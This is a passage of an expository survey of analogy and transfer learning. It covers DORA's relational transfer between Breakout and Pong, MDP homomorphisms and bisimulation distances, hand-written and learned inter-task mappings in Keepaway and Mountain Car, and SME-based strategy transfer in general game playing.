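Better evidence for DORA as a model of people comes from a task for children in which similarity and relations conflict, like the rows of circles that Gentner and Smith describe. An experimenter hides a sticker under one object in a row of three ordered by size, and the child must look under the object in the same relative place in a second row. One object in the child's row is identical to one in the experimenter's row but occupies a different place. With plain shapes, children aged three to four chose by relation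 54% of the time, those aged four to five 62%, and those aged five to six 95%. With detailed, colourful objects, the figures were 32%, 38% and 68%. DORA showed the same order of improvement when tested after 850, 1,500 and 2,500 learning trials, and it also did worse with the detailed objects. The researchers chose the number of trials that represented each age group, so the match is in the pattern of improvement, not its speed.

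### Does transfer require binding?

To test the role of binding, Doumas and colleagues weakened the mutual inhibition that makes DORA's units take turns, from −1 to −0.1. When they weakened it from the start, DORA learned no useful roles, still struggled at Breakout after 20,000 games, and did not transfer. When they weakened it only after DORA had reached a good level at Breakout, which it did within 1,000 games, the model failed at Pong.

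The second version is the more useful test, since it shows that having the right Breakout rules isn't enough for DORA to play Pong. But turning down the inhibition affects more than binding. The researchers say that everything DORA does, including retrieval from memory, mapping and inference, is based on competition between units. The circuit for "more" and "less" also works by letting one unit beat another. So the experiment shows that DORA needs its units to compete, and binding is only one of the things that depend on that competition.

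Three of the four other networks received the same objects as DORA, so the visual program alone can't explain the difference in transfer. But DORA also had information about Pong that the other networks never got. The network that learned from correct moves received the positions of the ball and both paddles over four screens, 24 numbers in all. In Breakout the correct move depends only on the horizontal positions, so training didn't teach the network to use the vertical ones. In Pong the correct move depends only on the vertical positions, and the network received no information that its outputs now moved the paddle up and down. DORA got this information by sampling the moves in Pong and recording what each one did to the paddle. Its transfer is zero-shot in the sense that it learned nothing from Pong's rewards.

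The other networks also had no varied experience before Breakout. Doumas and colleagues reply that starting from nothing is the convention in research on game-playing networks, and that pretraining would be pointless because such networks don't benefit from one task when learning another. But whether they can benefit is the point in dispute, and only DORA got the extra training on CLEVR pictures. As independent evidence, the researchers cite a network designed for questions about relations, which learned to judge whether two objects were the same. Its accuracy fell to chance on combinations of shape and colour that were missing from its training, although the training had included each shape and each colour. That is a serious failure, but it concerns one network with a narrow range of training examples.

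Doumas and colleagues add a biological argument in the 2019 preprint. If a network can't carry anything over from one task to the next, a brain built from such networks needs a separate one for each task, and evolution must have fixed their number in advance. Far more would then have to be innate than a general ability to learn relations. The argument holds for networks that share nothing between tasks, but a network that learned many related tasks together might well share a good deal between them.

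The claim that transfer requires explicit binding is therefore stronger than these results support. They show that a model with binding can transfer from Breakout to Pong, and that four networks without it, each trained only on Breakout, did not. Another network might still learn to keep roles and objects separate by itself. Doumas and colleagues accept any binding signal that is independent of the units it links, so a network that did transfer might refute their claim or might have developed such a signal during training. Finding out which would require looking inside the network. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, provide a harder test of the claim because they are trained on so many different tasks.

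### What the model was given

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter objected that programs like SME depend on descriptions that a programmer has written. DORA partly answers this objection because nobody gave it the relation "above", though its builders still made other choices.

The first choice was which relations to use. DORA had learned about sixteen relations from the Breakout screens, including wider and same-colour, but the researchers had it learn to play using only the horizontal relations between the paddle and the ball and between the ball's successive positions. They call this a simplifying assumption. The table of states grows exponentially with the number of relations, and adding just the vertical ones brings it to 81 rows. Restricting the relations also makes the analogy much easier to find, since a Breakout rule about the colour of the bricks would have nothing to map to in Pong.

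Two members of the team later addressed this problem in *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards* (Puebla and Doumas, 2022), which describes a program that selects relations according to the rewards it receives. The program keeps a decision tree for each action, which begins as a single estimate of how good the action is. For each candidate relation, it records how much the estimates would vary if it split them by that relation. After at least 100,000 observations, it makes the best split if the difference passes a statistical test of reliability.

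In Breakout, the candidates were the horizontal and vertical relations between paddle and ball, and the ball's movement in both directions. The researchers ran the program ten times for two million steps each, and every run beat random play. Eight runs averaged more than 50 points per game when each split had three branches (more, same and less), but only three did when each split was true or false. The method also found suitable relations in Pong and in Demon Attack, a shooting game with more relations to choose from.

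This removes part of the assumption, since the program has to learn that horizontal position matters in Breakout. The researchers still chose the short list of candidates and left out the wall of bricks, so the program could not learn the well-known strategy of tunneling through the wall and bouncing the ball behind it. The program also treats actions as plain labels such as RIGHT, which contain nothing for an analogy to match. Puebla and Doumas suppose that people first learn specific rules like these and generalize them later.

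DORA also starts with objects that another program has already separated. In *Predicate learning via neural oscillations supports one-shot generalization between video games*, Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2019) tried two such programs, a neural network that had already learned to outline objects and the simpler edge finder, and DORA behaved identically with both. That is a good sign for games with a few solid shapes on a plain background, but it is little evidence about photographs or crowded scenes, where much of the difficulty is deciding what counts as one object. The researchers call the edge finder a vast oversimplification of human vision.

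Finally, the two games are unusually similar. *Domain Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning on the Atari* (2018), a study of transfer between deep networks, describes Breakout and Pong as having very similar mechanics, although their images, actions, transitions and rewards differ. Little of that difference remains in DORA's descriptions of the games. Each game has a ball, a paddle to control and three moves, and the rules differ only in whether they refer to horizontal or vertical position. There is also no look-alike action that could be matched by mistake, as there was with the key on the river bank.

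Doumas and colleagues partly answered this by also testing DORA's relations on analogy problems outside the games. In 100 cross-mappings, where each object had an exact double in the opposite role, DORA paired the objects by role every time. It also succeeded every time when the two relations shared only about half their features and the objects shared none. The researchers constructed these small problems with one relation on each side, so the results show that DORA can ignore appearance but not that it can handle a large task.

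All the relations in the game simulations concern amounts, such as more height or less width. The researchers expect DORA to learn other relations too, since "chases", for example, is largely a matter of one thing moving towards another over time. They say the hard part is finding what all cases of a relation have in common, and the circuit for "more" and "less" solves this only for amounts. A relation such as "enables", which linked taking the key to unlocking the door, is not obviously based on an amount.

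## Matching actions by their effects

DORA could pair "up" with "right" only because it had relations to compare. An agent without relations may still know which states and rewards follow each of its actions. Reinforcement learning researchers have shown that this knowledge is enough to define a correspondence between two tasks, and to prove when a policy from one will still work in the other.

### A map that preserves what actions do

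Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the theory of the *MDP homomorphism*, a mapping of one task onto another that preserves rewards and transition probabilities. It has two parts. A state map f gives every state s a counterpart f(s) in the other task. An action map gₛ, which can differ from state to state, gives each action available in s a counterpart among the actions available in f(s). Write P and R for the transition probabilities and rewards of the original task, and P′ and R′ for those of its image. Then for all states s and t and every action a available in s:

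R′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a)

P′(f(s), gₛ(a), f(t)) = the sum of P(s, a, u) over all states u with f(u) = f(t)

The sum is needed because f may map several states to the same counterpart. The probability of reaching f(t) in the image must equal the total probability of reaching any of the states that f maps to f(t).

Merging states without this condition can make a task lose the Markov property. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example with two states from which the same action leads to different places. Once the two are merged, the result of that action depends on the agent's previous action.

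The action map has to depend on the state because one action can play different roles in different states. Ravindran and Barto (2004), in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, use a square grid whose goal lies on the diagonal from south-west to north-east. Cells A and B are mirror images across that diagonal, and stepping east from A or north from B brings the agent one step closer to the goal. Folding the grid along the diagonal merges A and B, and the map sends both steps to "east". But "north" from A still maps to "north", so "north" has a different counterpart in A than in B. If every action had to keep its name, the grid could not shrink at all. The reflection is also an *automorphism*, a mapping of a task onto itself that leaves its structure unchanged, and a task that has one allows several equally good correspondences.

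### Carrying a policy back to the target

To transfer a policy, the agent needs a homomorphism from the target to the source, even though the knowledge moves from source to target. Every target state must have a counterpart in the source because the agent needs to know what to do in whichever target state it reaches. In target state s, the agent looks up the counterpart f(s), finds the source policy's action there, and takes a target action that maps to it. Ravindran calls this *lifting* the policy.

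Several target actions may map to the same source action, like the three joystick positions in Phoenix that all move the player left. In this case, *Using Homomorphisms to Transfer Options across Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Soni and Singh, 2006) divides the source policy's probability of taking that action equally among the target actions that map to it. SME's one-to-one rule would have allowed only one of them to match.

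Ravindran proves that if the source policy is optimal, the lifted policy is optimal too. The proof is by induction on the number of actions remaining. With one action left, a target action and its source counterpart have the same value because they earn the same reward. Suppose the values agree whenever n actions remain. With n + 1 remaining, an action's value is its reward plus the discounted average value of the possible next states. The rewards are equal, so it remains to compare the averages. The map f groups the possible next states in the target task by source state. By assumption, every state in a group has the same value as its source state, and by the transition condition, the group's total probability equals that of the source state. The averages are therefore equal, and the values agree for any number of remaining actions.

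The best action in f(s) is therefore the counterpart of a best action in s. This conclusion depends on the proof matching actions one by one, because Ravindran notes that two tasks can have states of equal value whose best actions are unrelated. In that case, the source policy doesn't help in choosing actions in the target task.

### A corridor and a shaft

In one example task, an agent starts at the left end of a three-cell corridor and can move left or right. In another, it starts at the bottom of a three-cell shaft and can move up or down. In both, reaching the far end gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. If every move succeeds, the agent gets the reward on its second move, so the starting cell has a value of 0.90 in both tasks.

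Ravindran extends an algorithm by Dean and Givan that can find the correspondence here without using any names. It works on a table of state–action pairs, which in this case would hold both tasks, and first groups the pairs that earn the same reward. "Right" from the middle of the corridor and "up" from the middle of the shaft are the only moves that earn a reward of 1, so they form a group, which separates the two middle cells from all the others.

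The algorithm then splits any group whose members lead to different kinds of state. Among the unrewarded moves, only "right" from the left-hand cell and "up" from the bottom cell lead to a middle cell, so these two form a new group. This separates the two starting cells from the two ends. One more split separates "left" and "down" from any action after the task has finished. The result pairs the left cell with the bottom cell, the two middle cells with each other, and the right cell with the top cell. It also pairs the action "right" with "up".

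Now suppose that "up" works only eight times in ten and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. From the middle of the shaft, "up" earns 0.8 on average and its counterpart in the corridor earns 1, so the algorithm puts the two actions in different groups at the first step. Later steps then separate everything except the two finished states, which still match. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008), in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, call homomorphisms brittle for this reason. A small change in a probability can destroy an exact match, which is a problem for an agent that estimates its probabilities from data.

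Always moving up is still the best policy, even though the match fails. "Down" earns no reward, so moving up stays best however unreliable "up" becomes, as long as it sometimes works. The middle cell is worth about 0.98, by the same calculation as for the door with the stiff lock. The value w of the bottom cell satisfies w = 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × w), which gives about 0.86.

The carried policy can fail only if the agent has something better to do. Suppose both tasks have a back exit at the starting cell, which is worth 0.50 and ends the task. The agent takes it by pressing "left" in the corridor or "down" in the shaft. In the corridor, going right is worth 0.90, so the agent learns to ignore the exit. In the shaft, the better choice depends on how often "up" works.

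| Chance that "up" works | Value of climbing from the bottom | Value of the back exit | Loss from the carried policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.50 | none |
| 25% | 0.53 | 0.50 | none |
| 20% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The policy stops being optimal when the chance falls below about 23%. In every row, "up" is the counterpart of "right" and is still the only way to the top. The policy carries over unless the mismatch is large enough to change how the actions rank.

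### How far apart are two states?

An exact match is too strict a test, so Taylor and colleagues replaced it with a distance. They start from *bisimulation*, an older notion under which two states match only if each action has the same effect in both. Their *lax bisimulation* lets the actions differ. Two states match if, for every action in either state, some action in the other earns the same reward and leads to matching states with the same probabilities. Taylor and colleagues prove that two states match in this sense exactly when some homomorphism sends them to the same state.

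The distance is built up from actions. For action a in state s and action b in state u, it is

δ((s, a), (u, b)) = cᵣ |R(s, a) − R(u, b)| + cₚ K(P(s, a), P(u, b))

The constants cᵣ and cₚ set the weights of rewards and next states. K is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other, with the distance between states measured by d. To get d(s, u), match each action in either state to the closest action in the other, and take the largest of the distances between matched actions. Since d appears in its own definition, it is computed by setting all distances to zero and applying the formula repeatedly until the values converge.

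If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the constants are not negative, cᵣ + cₚ ≤ 1, and the discount factor is no larger than cₚ, then

cᵣ |V∗(s) − V∗(u)| ≤ d(s, u)

where V∗ is the value of a state under the best policy. States that are close in this distance must have similar values. With a discount of 0.9, cₚ has to be at least 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 for cᵣ.

Taylor and colleagues demonstrate the benefit on a cross-shaped maze. Four arms of six cells each meet at a central cell that gives a reward of 1, and each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8. Going south in the northern arm is equivalent to going north in the southern arm, since both lead toward the centre. Under ordinary bisimulation, no two of the 25 cells match. With the lax distance, a simple procedure that groups cells within a chosen tolerance quickly got down to six or seven groups, close to the natural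 grouping of cells by their number of steps from the centre. With the ordinary distance, the procedure groups neighbouring cells first, although neighbours can behave quite differently.

The bound can still be very loose. For the corridor and the shaft without the back exits, with "up" working 80% of the time, the distance between the two starting cells is about 0.09. Dividing by cᵣ = 0.1 bounds the difference in value at 0.91, when the real difference is 0.04 and no state in either task is worth more than 1. The bound is this loose because the distance covers the worst actions as well as the best, including ones a sensible agent would never take. For example, "left" from the middle has to be matched with "down" from the middle, and both return the agent to the starting cells, where the mismatch is counted again.

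### What a carried policy can lose

An agent that transfers a policy cares less about the difference in value between two states than about what it loses by following the old policy in the new task. Ravindran and Barto bound this loss for *approximate homomorphisms*, in which the image has the average behaviour of the states and actions that map to it. Let Kᵣ be the largest error in any reward, Kₚ the largest total error in the transition probabilities of any action, and D the gap between the highest and lowest rewards in the image. With a discount factor γ, the loss is at most

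2/(1 − γ) × (Kᵣ + γ/(1 − γ) × D × Kₚ/2)

For the corridor and the shaft, Kᵣ is 0.2, Kₚ is 0.4 and D is 1, so the formula allows a loss of up to 40, but the actual loss is zero. Ravindran and Barto point out that a transferred policy can be perfect even when the match is poor, because the agent only has to rank the best action first in each state.

Recent theory has tightened these guarantees. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance directly between states of two different tasks and prove that it behaves as a distance should. For example, going from one task to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. The main version assumes that both tasks have the same actions. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, remove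 that restriction by matching actions as Taylor and colleagues do. The distance now has a weight of 1 on rewards and γ on what follows. If the agent replaces each source action with the closest target action, its loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (the largest distance between a target state and its counterpart) + (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) × (the loss of the policy in the source itself)

The last term covers an agent that had not fully mastered the source task. In the shaft the bound comes to about 18, less than half of 40 but still far above any possible loss.

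In tests on small random tasks with 20 states and five actions, a hundred for each of nine discount factors, the bound always held. A measure that earlier researchers had used to compare tasks failed as a bound. But Tao and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all their results divide by 1 − γ, so these bounds go to infinity as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The guarantees are therefore weakest for agents that plan far ahead, which have the most to gain from transfer.

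### Matching part of a task

Most similar tasks differ somewhere, so a mapping that has to cover everything will fail. Ravindran's *partial homomorphism* avoids this by requiring the conditions to hold only on a chosen set of states and actions. The rest all map to a single dead-end state. For example, a shoe and a hammer behave alike for hitting a nail, though they differ in nearly every other use. The lifted policy then specifies actions only for the chosen states.

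A partial match can still greatly reduce how much an agent has to learn. Ravindran and Barto (2003), in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, describe a building with five similar rooms, in each of which the agent has to collect an object and leave. The building as a whole has no useful smaller image, but a single policy for this task works in all five rooms. They also extend the definition to actions that take several time steps, whose durations must match as well as their outcomes.

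Nagy and colleagues define analogy as a partial homomorphism of this kind. In their example of the child with a first email account, the state map pairs matching states and the action map pairs matching actions. (They write the map from source to target, which makes no difference where each element has exactly one counterpart.) Low-level actions such as typing individual letters have no counterparts, so the child has to work out which series of keystrokes corresponds to unlocking. When a parent says that the password is the key to the account, the parent supplies part of the map, and the child has fewer possibilities to consider for the rest.

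Under this definition, turning the key needs no counterpart, because it can lie outside the chosen set. But the definition doesn't determine which actions belong in the set. A mapping that covers only one action in each task, such as waiting in both, would satisfy the conditions but be useless. SME uses systematicity to favour large connected matches. Nagy and colleagues instead rely on what is relevant in the context, and they leave open how to search for good mappings. They present their account as a sketch of a theory and don't implement it in a program.

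Soni and Singh instead dropped the requirement that rewards agree. They gave a program policies for rearranging three to six blocks, then had it learn to reverse a stack of seven. The program could use the old policies as ready-made skills and learned from experience when to use them. When the old policies also reversed a stack, all of them sped up learning. When they only laid the blocks out on a table, a likely step in reversing a stack, the six-block policy helped the most, but the three-block and four-block policies made learning slower than starting from scratch. Soni and Singh suspect that the small policies were a distraction because they applied in so many states, often ones where laying out blocks was no use. A mapping that preserves only the transitions shows how to carry out an old skill in the new task, but not whether the skill is useful there.

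Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, argue that homomorphisms are too narrow even in their relaxed forms, because they mainly capture symmetries and cases where some features of the state don't matter. In their alternative, a step in the simple task stands for anything the agent can achieve in the detailed one. If the simple task has a step from one region to another, some policy in the detailed task must get the agent across with a similar probability and in a similarly short time. They prove that good policies for the simple task then yield nearly optimal ones for the detailed task. This would suit the password, since logging in takes many keystrokes. However, somebody still has to supply the map from detailed states to regions, because their algorithm can't change it.

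Vereecken and colleagues instead describe the states of both tasks in a shared vocabulary of predicted outcomes. They prove that for a certain class of tasks the policy transfers without loss wherever the descriptions overlap. Outside the overlap the agent has nothing to transfer, so they use the descriptions to build short reusable skills rather than whole policies.

### What the agent has to know

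All these comparisons require the transition probabilities and rewards of both tasks. This is a strange requirement for transfer, because an agent that knows them for the target task could compute the best policy directly. The comparison then saves computation but no experience. To save experience as well, the agent has to use a rough estimate of the target's probabilities and rewards.

Tao and colleagues calculate how much data would guarantee a good estimate of the distance. With a reward range of R, a task of N states and a discount factor γ, being within ε of the true distance with probability 1 − α takes

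ln(2/α) × γ²R²N² / (2ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

observations of every action in every state. For the three-cell corridor, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 13 million observations of each action in each cell. The figure is a worst-case guarantee, and an agent would learn how a corridor works far sooner. But it shows how little the theory can promise to an agent that has just arrived in a new task.

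These methods also require heavy computation. Finding the distances means solving a small transport problem for every pair of states and every pair of actions, repeatedly, until the distances converge. Tao and colleagues reduce the work by comparing only states from different tasks. Ravindran's grouping algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of state–action pairs, which is manageable for a task as small as a corridor, but each feature added to a task's description multiplies the number of states. Ravindran and Barto found that an unrestricted search for mappings between feature-based descriptions of tasks leads to a combinatorial explosion, and Soni and Singh describe the discovery of homomorphisms as NP-hard.

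Researchers have therefore narrowed the search by hand or trained neural networks to learn a mapping from experience. Soni and Singh supplied the action map themselves, along with a rule for which target variables could correspond to which source variables. In a simplified football game, for instance, the distance to either of two teammates could correspond to the distance to the only teammate in the smaller game. The program generated the possible state maps from this rule and learned which one to use in each situation.

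## Carrying strategies between games with different vocabularies

If a person supplies the whole mapping, and not only the action map as Soni and Singh did, researchers can measure how much a correspondence is worth before they ask a program to find one. Taylor, Stone and Liu (2007), in *Transfer Learning via Inter-Task Mappings for Temporal Difference Learning*, did this with a football exercise called Keepaway. (This is a different Taylor from the one who worked on lax bisimulation.)

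### A mapping written by hand

In Keepaway, a team of simulated players called keepers tries to hold on to the ball inside a 25-metre square while a second team, the takers, tries to win it. The smaller version has three keepers and two takers. The keeper with the ball can hold it, pass to the closest teammate or pass to the second closest, and the other keepers follow fixed rules. The keeper decides using 13 state variables, all distances and angles, and earns a point for every time step the ball stays in play. The larger version has four keepers, three takers, 19 state variables and a new action, "pass to the third closest teammate".

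An *inter-task mapping* consists of two lists. One pairs each target action with the most similar source action, and the other does the same for state variables. Like a homomorphism used for transfer, it maps from target to source. Taylor and colleagues paired "hold" with "hold" and the first two passes with the source passes of the same name. They paired the new pass with "pass to the second closest teammate", so two target actions shared that source action.

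The players store what they learn as numerical weights. Each weight belongs to one action and a narrow range of one state variable, and an action's value is the sum of the weights that apply at that moment. To transfer them, the program copies each weight to every matching place in the larger game and fills the remaining places with the average of the copied weights. At first the players can't tell the second and third passes apart and have to learn the difference by playing.

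Training lasted until the keepers held the ball for an average of 11.5 seconds. The table gives hours of simulated play, averaged over at least 25 runs.

| Episodes of the smaller game | Hours in the smaller game | Hours in the larger game | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| 250 | 0.7 | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| 3,000 | 9.7 | 9.1 | 18.8 |
| 6,000 | 21.7 | 8.6 | 30.2 |

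Playing the smaller game for about 40 minutes saved nearly 14 hours of training in the larger one, but part of this saving was due to a poor setting in the learning method. The players chose a random action 1% of the time. When Taylor and colleagues raised this to 5%, players without transfer needed only 17.6 hours, and players who had first played 1,000 episodes of the smaller game needed 12.8. Transfer then saved 27% of the training time in the larger game, down from 45%.

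The transferred players were hardly better at the start. After 1,000 episodes of the smaller game, they held the ball for 8.9 seconds in their first attempts at the larger one, compared with 8.5 for untrained players, a difference that could be due to chance. The copied weights made learning faster but did not produce zero-shot transfer, and the players could correct mistakes in the mapping as they learned. When the researchers deliberately paired the new pass with "hold", players with 3,000 episodes of earlier practice needed 10.3 hours instead of 9.1. Leaving the new action and variables without counterparts raised the time to 12.0 hours.

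Practising with the wrong reward did more harm. In a version called Giveaway, the keepers lost a point for every time step they kept the ball, so the best policy was to let the takers have it. Players who practised Giveaway for 3,000 episodes then needed 32.9 hours to learn the larger Keepaway game, significantly longer than players who started from scratch. This *negative transfer* happened even though every action had the same physical effect in both games.

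Training on Knight Joust, a much less similar game, helped. The player moves a piece across a board while an opponent tries to catch it, either stepping forward or jumping to one side. Taylor and colleagues paired "hold" with stepping forward and the passes with the jumps, because in both games the player should carry on while it is safe and do something else when an opponent gets close. After 50,000 quick games of Knight Joust, the keepers needed 18.9 hours instead of 30.8.

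### Finding the mapping from diagrams of the task

In *Value-Function-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning Using Structure Mapping*, Liu and Stone (2006) used a specialized version of SME to find the Keepaway mapping automatically. Their program represents each action as a diagram, called a *qualitative dynamic Bayes network*, and compares the diagrams. Each diagram shows every state variable at the current and next time steps, with links showing which values depend on which. Labels on the links give the kind of dependence, such as "does not change" or "decreases", but not probabilities.

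In the diagram for "hold", the keeper's distance from the centre of the field does not change and its distance to the two nearest takers decreases. In the diagram for a pass, the keeper's distance to the receiving teammate decreases, as do that teammate's distances to the same two takers. The program can therefore distinguish a pass from a hold without knowing the actions' names.

To score a mapping, the program takes each variable in each action and divides the number of matched links by the number of distinct links in the two diagrams together. If a variable has three outgoing links in one game and four in the other, and two match, its score is 2/(3 + 4 − 2), or 0.4. The program searches for the mapping with the highest total.

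SME's one-to-one rule leaves the new pass unmatched, so the program adds a second stage that pairs each leftover action with the source action whose diagram fits it best. For actions and the variables players could observe, the resulting mapping exactly matched the handwritten one. Liu and Stone ran no new games because the savings already found with the handwritten mapping applied directly.

The search took more than a day, while learning the larger game from scratch took only about 15 hours of real time. One mapping can serve many learners, so the search may still be worthwhile. The more serious limitation is that the researchers drew the diagrams themselves, using their knowledge of football and of the takers' strategy. They even had to add variables that the players never saw, because the original ones were not enough to describe what the actions did. Chalmers and colleagues' objection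 to hand-made descriptions applies here too.

### Testing candidate mappings on a little experience

An agent can avoid hand-made diagrams by collecting its own data. *Autonomous Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (Taylor, Kuhlmann and Stone, 2008) presents MASTER, a method that does this, and tests it on Mountain Car. In the standard version, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Its state is a position and a velocity, and its actions are left, neutral and right. The target task turns the valley into a bowl, with two positions, two velocities and five actions: neutral, west, east, south and north.

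The agent first learns the source task and records what each action did. It then acts at random in the target task for a few episodes and trains small neural networks to predict the next state. For each candidate mapping, it translates the source records into the target task's states and actions and measures the networks' prediction error. A good mapping gives a low error because it turns real steps in the source task into ones that could plausibly happen in the target task. The agent tests the mappings offline, which takes computing time but no further experience.

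Pairing the state variables in 16 ways and the actions in 15 gave 240 combinations to test. The best state mapping paired positions with positions and velocities with velocities, with an average error of 0.011, compared with 0.025 for the next best. The actions were harder to separate. For "west", the error was 0.0095 with "left", 0.0088 with "neutral" and 0.0127 with "right". "Neutral" had a lower error than "left" because the mapping copies the valley's one velocity into both of the bowl's velocities, so a translated "left" changes both, while "west" changes only one.

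The agent used all three actions, weighting each by the inverse of its error. For "west", this gave "neutral" 38% of the weight, "left" 35%, and "right", which pushes the wrong way, 26%. From the 2nd to the 473rd episode, the agent did significantly better than one without transfer, even with this imprecise mapping, although a hand-written mapping did slightly better. Averaging over all possible mappings of both states and actions made learning much worse than no transfer.

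Taylor and colleagues found that 25 episodes of the source task and 10 of the target were enough. The agent with transfer stayed ahead until episode 474, even after they counted those 35 episodes against it.

High errors can also indicate that an action has no counterpart. When the researchers added a hand brake to the bowl but not to the valley, every valley action matched it badly, with errors of 0.17 to 0.20. When the valley also had a hand brake, the error between the two brakes was 0.01. The researchers suggest that an agent might use such errors to recognize a new kind of action, but they did not build this into the method.

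MASTER has two main weaknesses. The number of candidates grows exponentially, and matching each of the 19 variables in the larger Keepaway game to any of the 13 in the smaller one would give more than 10²¹ state mappings. MASTER also ignores rewards, so if the goal moved to the opposite corner of the bowl, the errors would stay the same even though the old policy would probably drive the car the wrong way.

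### Matching the rules of the games

In *general game playing*, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and has to play without human help. Unlike the Mountain Car agent, the program has a complete description of how the game works, but competition organizers replace every game-specific word with an arbitrary one so that it can't recognize a chess knight by its name.

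In *Graph-Based Domain Mapping for Transfer Learning in General Games*, Kuhlmann and Stone turn a game's rules into a graph that ignores names. The graph has a node for each term in each rule, links from each relation to its arguments, and links that record the order of arguments and repeated uses of the same word. They prove that two game descriptions are the same apart from their names if and only if their graphs match exactly.

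Similar games don't match exactly, so the program makes altered copies of the games it knows, for example with a larger board or the opposite goal, and compares the new game with them. With about 100 known games, the search never took more than 27 seconds. The method fails when a variant changes many rules at once.

The program values each move by the position it produces, so carrying a strategy to a new game requires matching positions but not actions. For tic-tac-toe with the goal reversed, the program starts by subtracting each old value from 100. After 10,000 matches of the ordinary game, it stayed significantly ahead of a beginner for 700 matches of the reversed one. In a tiny version of chess, experience on a 3 × 3 board helped for the first 1,200 matches on a 4 × 4 board. Between 2,500 and 4,000 matches, however, the experienced programs did worse than the one that had started from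 nothing, perhaps because what they had learned was too specific to the small board.

Approximate matching can handle changes that nobody listed in advance. In *Distance-Based Mapping for General Game Playing*, Jung and Hoey estimate how many edits would turn the surroundings of one symbol into those of another, and pair the closest symbols. On three versions of checkers with mandatory jumps, their slower method correctly paired every shared non-numeric symbol in about 35 seconds. Their faster method took about two seconds and got 81% to 86% right.

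Less closely related games gave mixed results. Between chess and checkers, the faster method sensibly paired capturing with jumping, but it also paired *en passant*, a special pawn capture, with the relation "greater than". Jung and Hoey did not test whether any of these mappings helped a program play.

### From reading a scroll to drinking a potion

The work on Keepaway, Mountain Car and tiny chess transferred numerical values. Hinrichs and Forbus (2011), in *Transfer Learning through Analogy in Games*, transferred explicit strategies and used SME to translate them.

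The work used three families of simple grid games written in the general game playing language. In Escape, an explorer gets past obstacles by building bridges and rafts or breaking through walls. In Wargame, a soldier has to find and fire weapons to get out of a maze. In Micro-Rogue, a hero takes a magic amulet out of a dungeon full of monsters, helped by potions and scrolls whose effects are unknown at first.

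The program learns a game by experiment. It may have the hero walk up to a snake to find out what the snake does, and it learns from the result even though the hero always dies. After a win, the program turns the record of the game into a plan with several levels. One plan for winning Micro-Rogue is to get the weapon, get the armour, reduce the snake's health to zero, get the amulet and go to the exit. Each of these tasks has its own plan.

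The program adds a game-specific prefix to every predicate (the word for a relation, type or action) except the language's eight built-in terms. Two games therefore share almost no vocabulary, and the original SME, which matches only identical relations, could match little between them. Suppose the program has learned that reading a scroll restores the hero's health, and the new game has potions to "quaff", or drink. It has to match "potion" to "scroll" and "quaff" to "read".

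To carry strategies between games, the program first analyses how each game's rules use their words. It works out, for example, that "potion" names a type of object, that "health" is a quantity, and that "quaff" is an action that can affect the hero's health. The researchers supplied these general categories, but the program assigns each new game's words to them by itself.

*Minimal ascension* lets later versions of SME match different predicates that share a close category, here one at most two levels above them. "Scroll" can match "potion" because both name types of object, but it can match "weapon" for the same reason, so SME has to use the larger structure around the words to choose between them.

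*Metamapping* treats the predicates themselves as objects and compares everything the analysis found about them. For example, "read" and "quaff" are both actions that can affect the hero's health. SME aligns these facts as it would align facts about planets and electrons, and thereby pairs the two words.

The transfer takes five steps:

1. The program adds the results of its analysis to the descriptions of both games.
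2. SME finds the best mapping between them, using minimal ascension. Since the descriptions now include facts about predicates, this mapping contains the metamapping as well.
3. The program keeps only the candidate inferences that involve learned knowledge, such as strategies and threats.
4. It translates them into the target's vocabulary. If the two techniques disagree about a word, it follows minimal ascension.
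5. It replaces SME's placeholders with actual things in the target game.

In the example, reading the scroll produces a positive change in the hero's health in the source game. The translated inference is that quaffing the potion produces "something like a positive change". The program resolves this placeholder easily because "positive change" is a general term that means the same in every game. For a placeholder that stands for a location, the program finds the object at that location in the source game and uses the position of its counterpart in the target game.

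Each description contains 500 to 1,000 statements. Hinrichs and Forbus gave SME only the games' simple facts and the results of the analysis. They had originally expected the games' rules to supply useful structure for the match, but the rules led SME to produce too many irrelevant pairings, so they left them out.

### The evaluation

An independent evaluator designed the test games and withheld the final ones until Hinrichs and Forbus had frozen their program. They then checked by hand how often the program had paired different predicates correctly across 41 pairs of source and target games.

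| Games | Pairs | Minimal ascension correct | Metamapping correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 14 | 94% | 72% |
| Micro-Rogue | 10 | 72% | 43% |
| Wargame | 10 | 82% | 74% |
| Different kinds of game | 7 | 24% | 42% |
| All | 41 | 75% | 59% |

Minimal ascension was more accurate overall, and it was almost always right when the two techniques conflicted. Metamapping covered more of the vocabulary, so the program used it where minimal ascension produced no match.

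The researchers measured the benefit of transfer with a *regret* score, which is higher when transfer helps more. They plotted the best score so far after each trial, with and without transfer, and stopped when the learner without transfer first won or after ten trials. Regret is the area between the two curves as a percentage of the whole chart. Suppose the best scores without transfer over four trials are 0, 0, 50 and 100, and the learner with transfer scores 100 from the first trial. If each trial counts as a strip of equal width, the areas under the curves are 150 and 400, the whole chart has an area of 400, and the regret is 62.5%.

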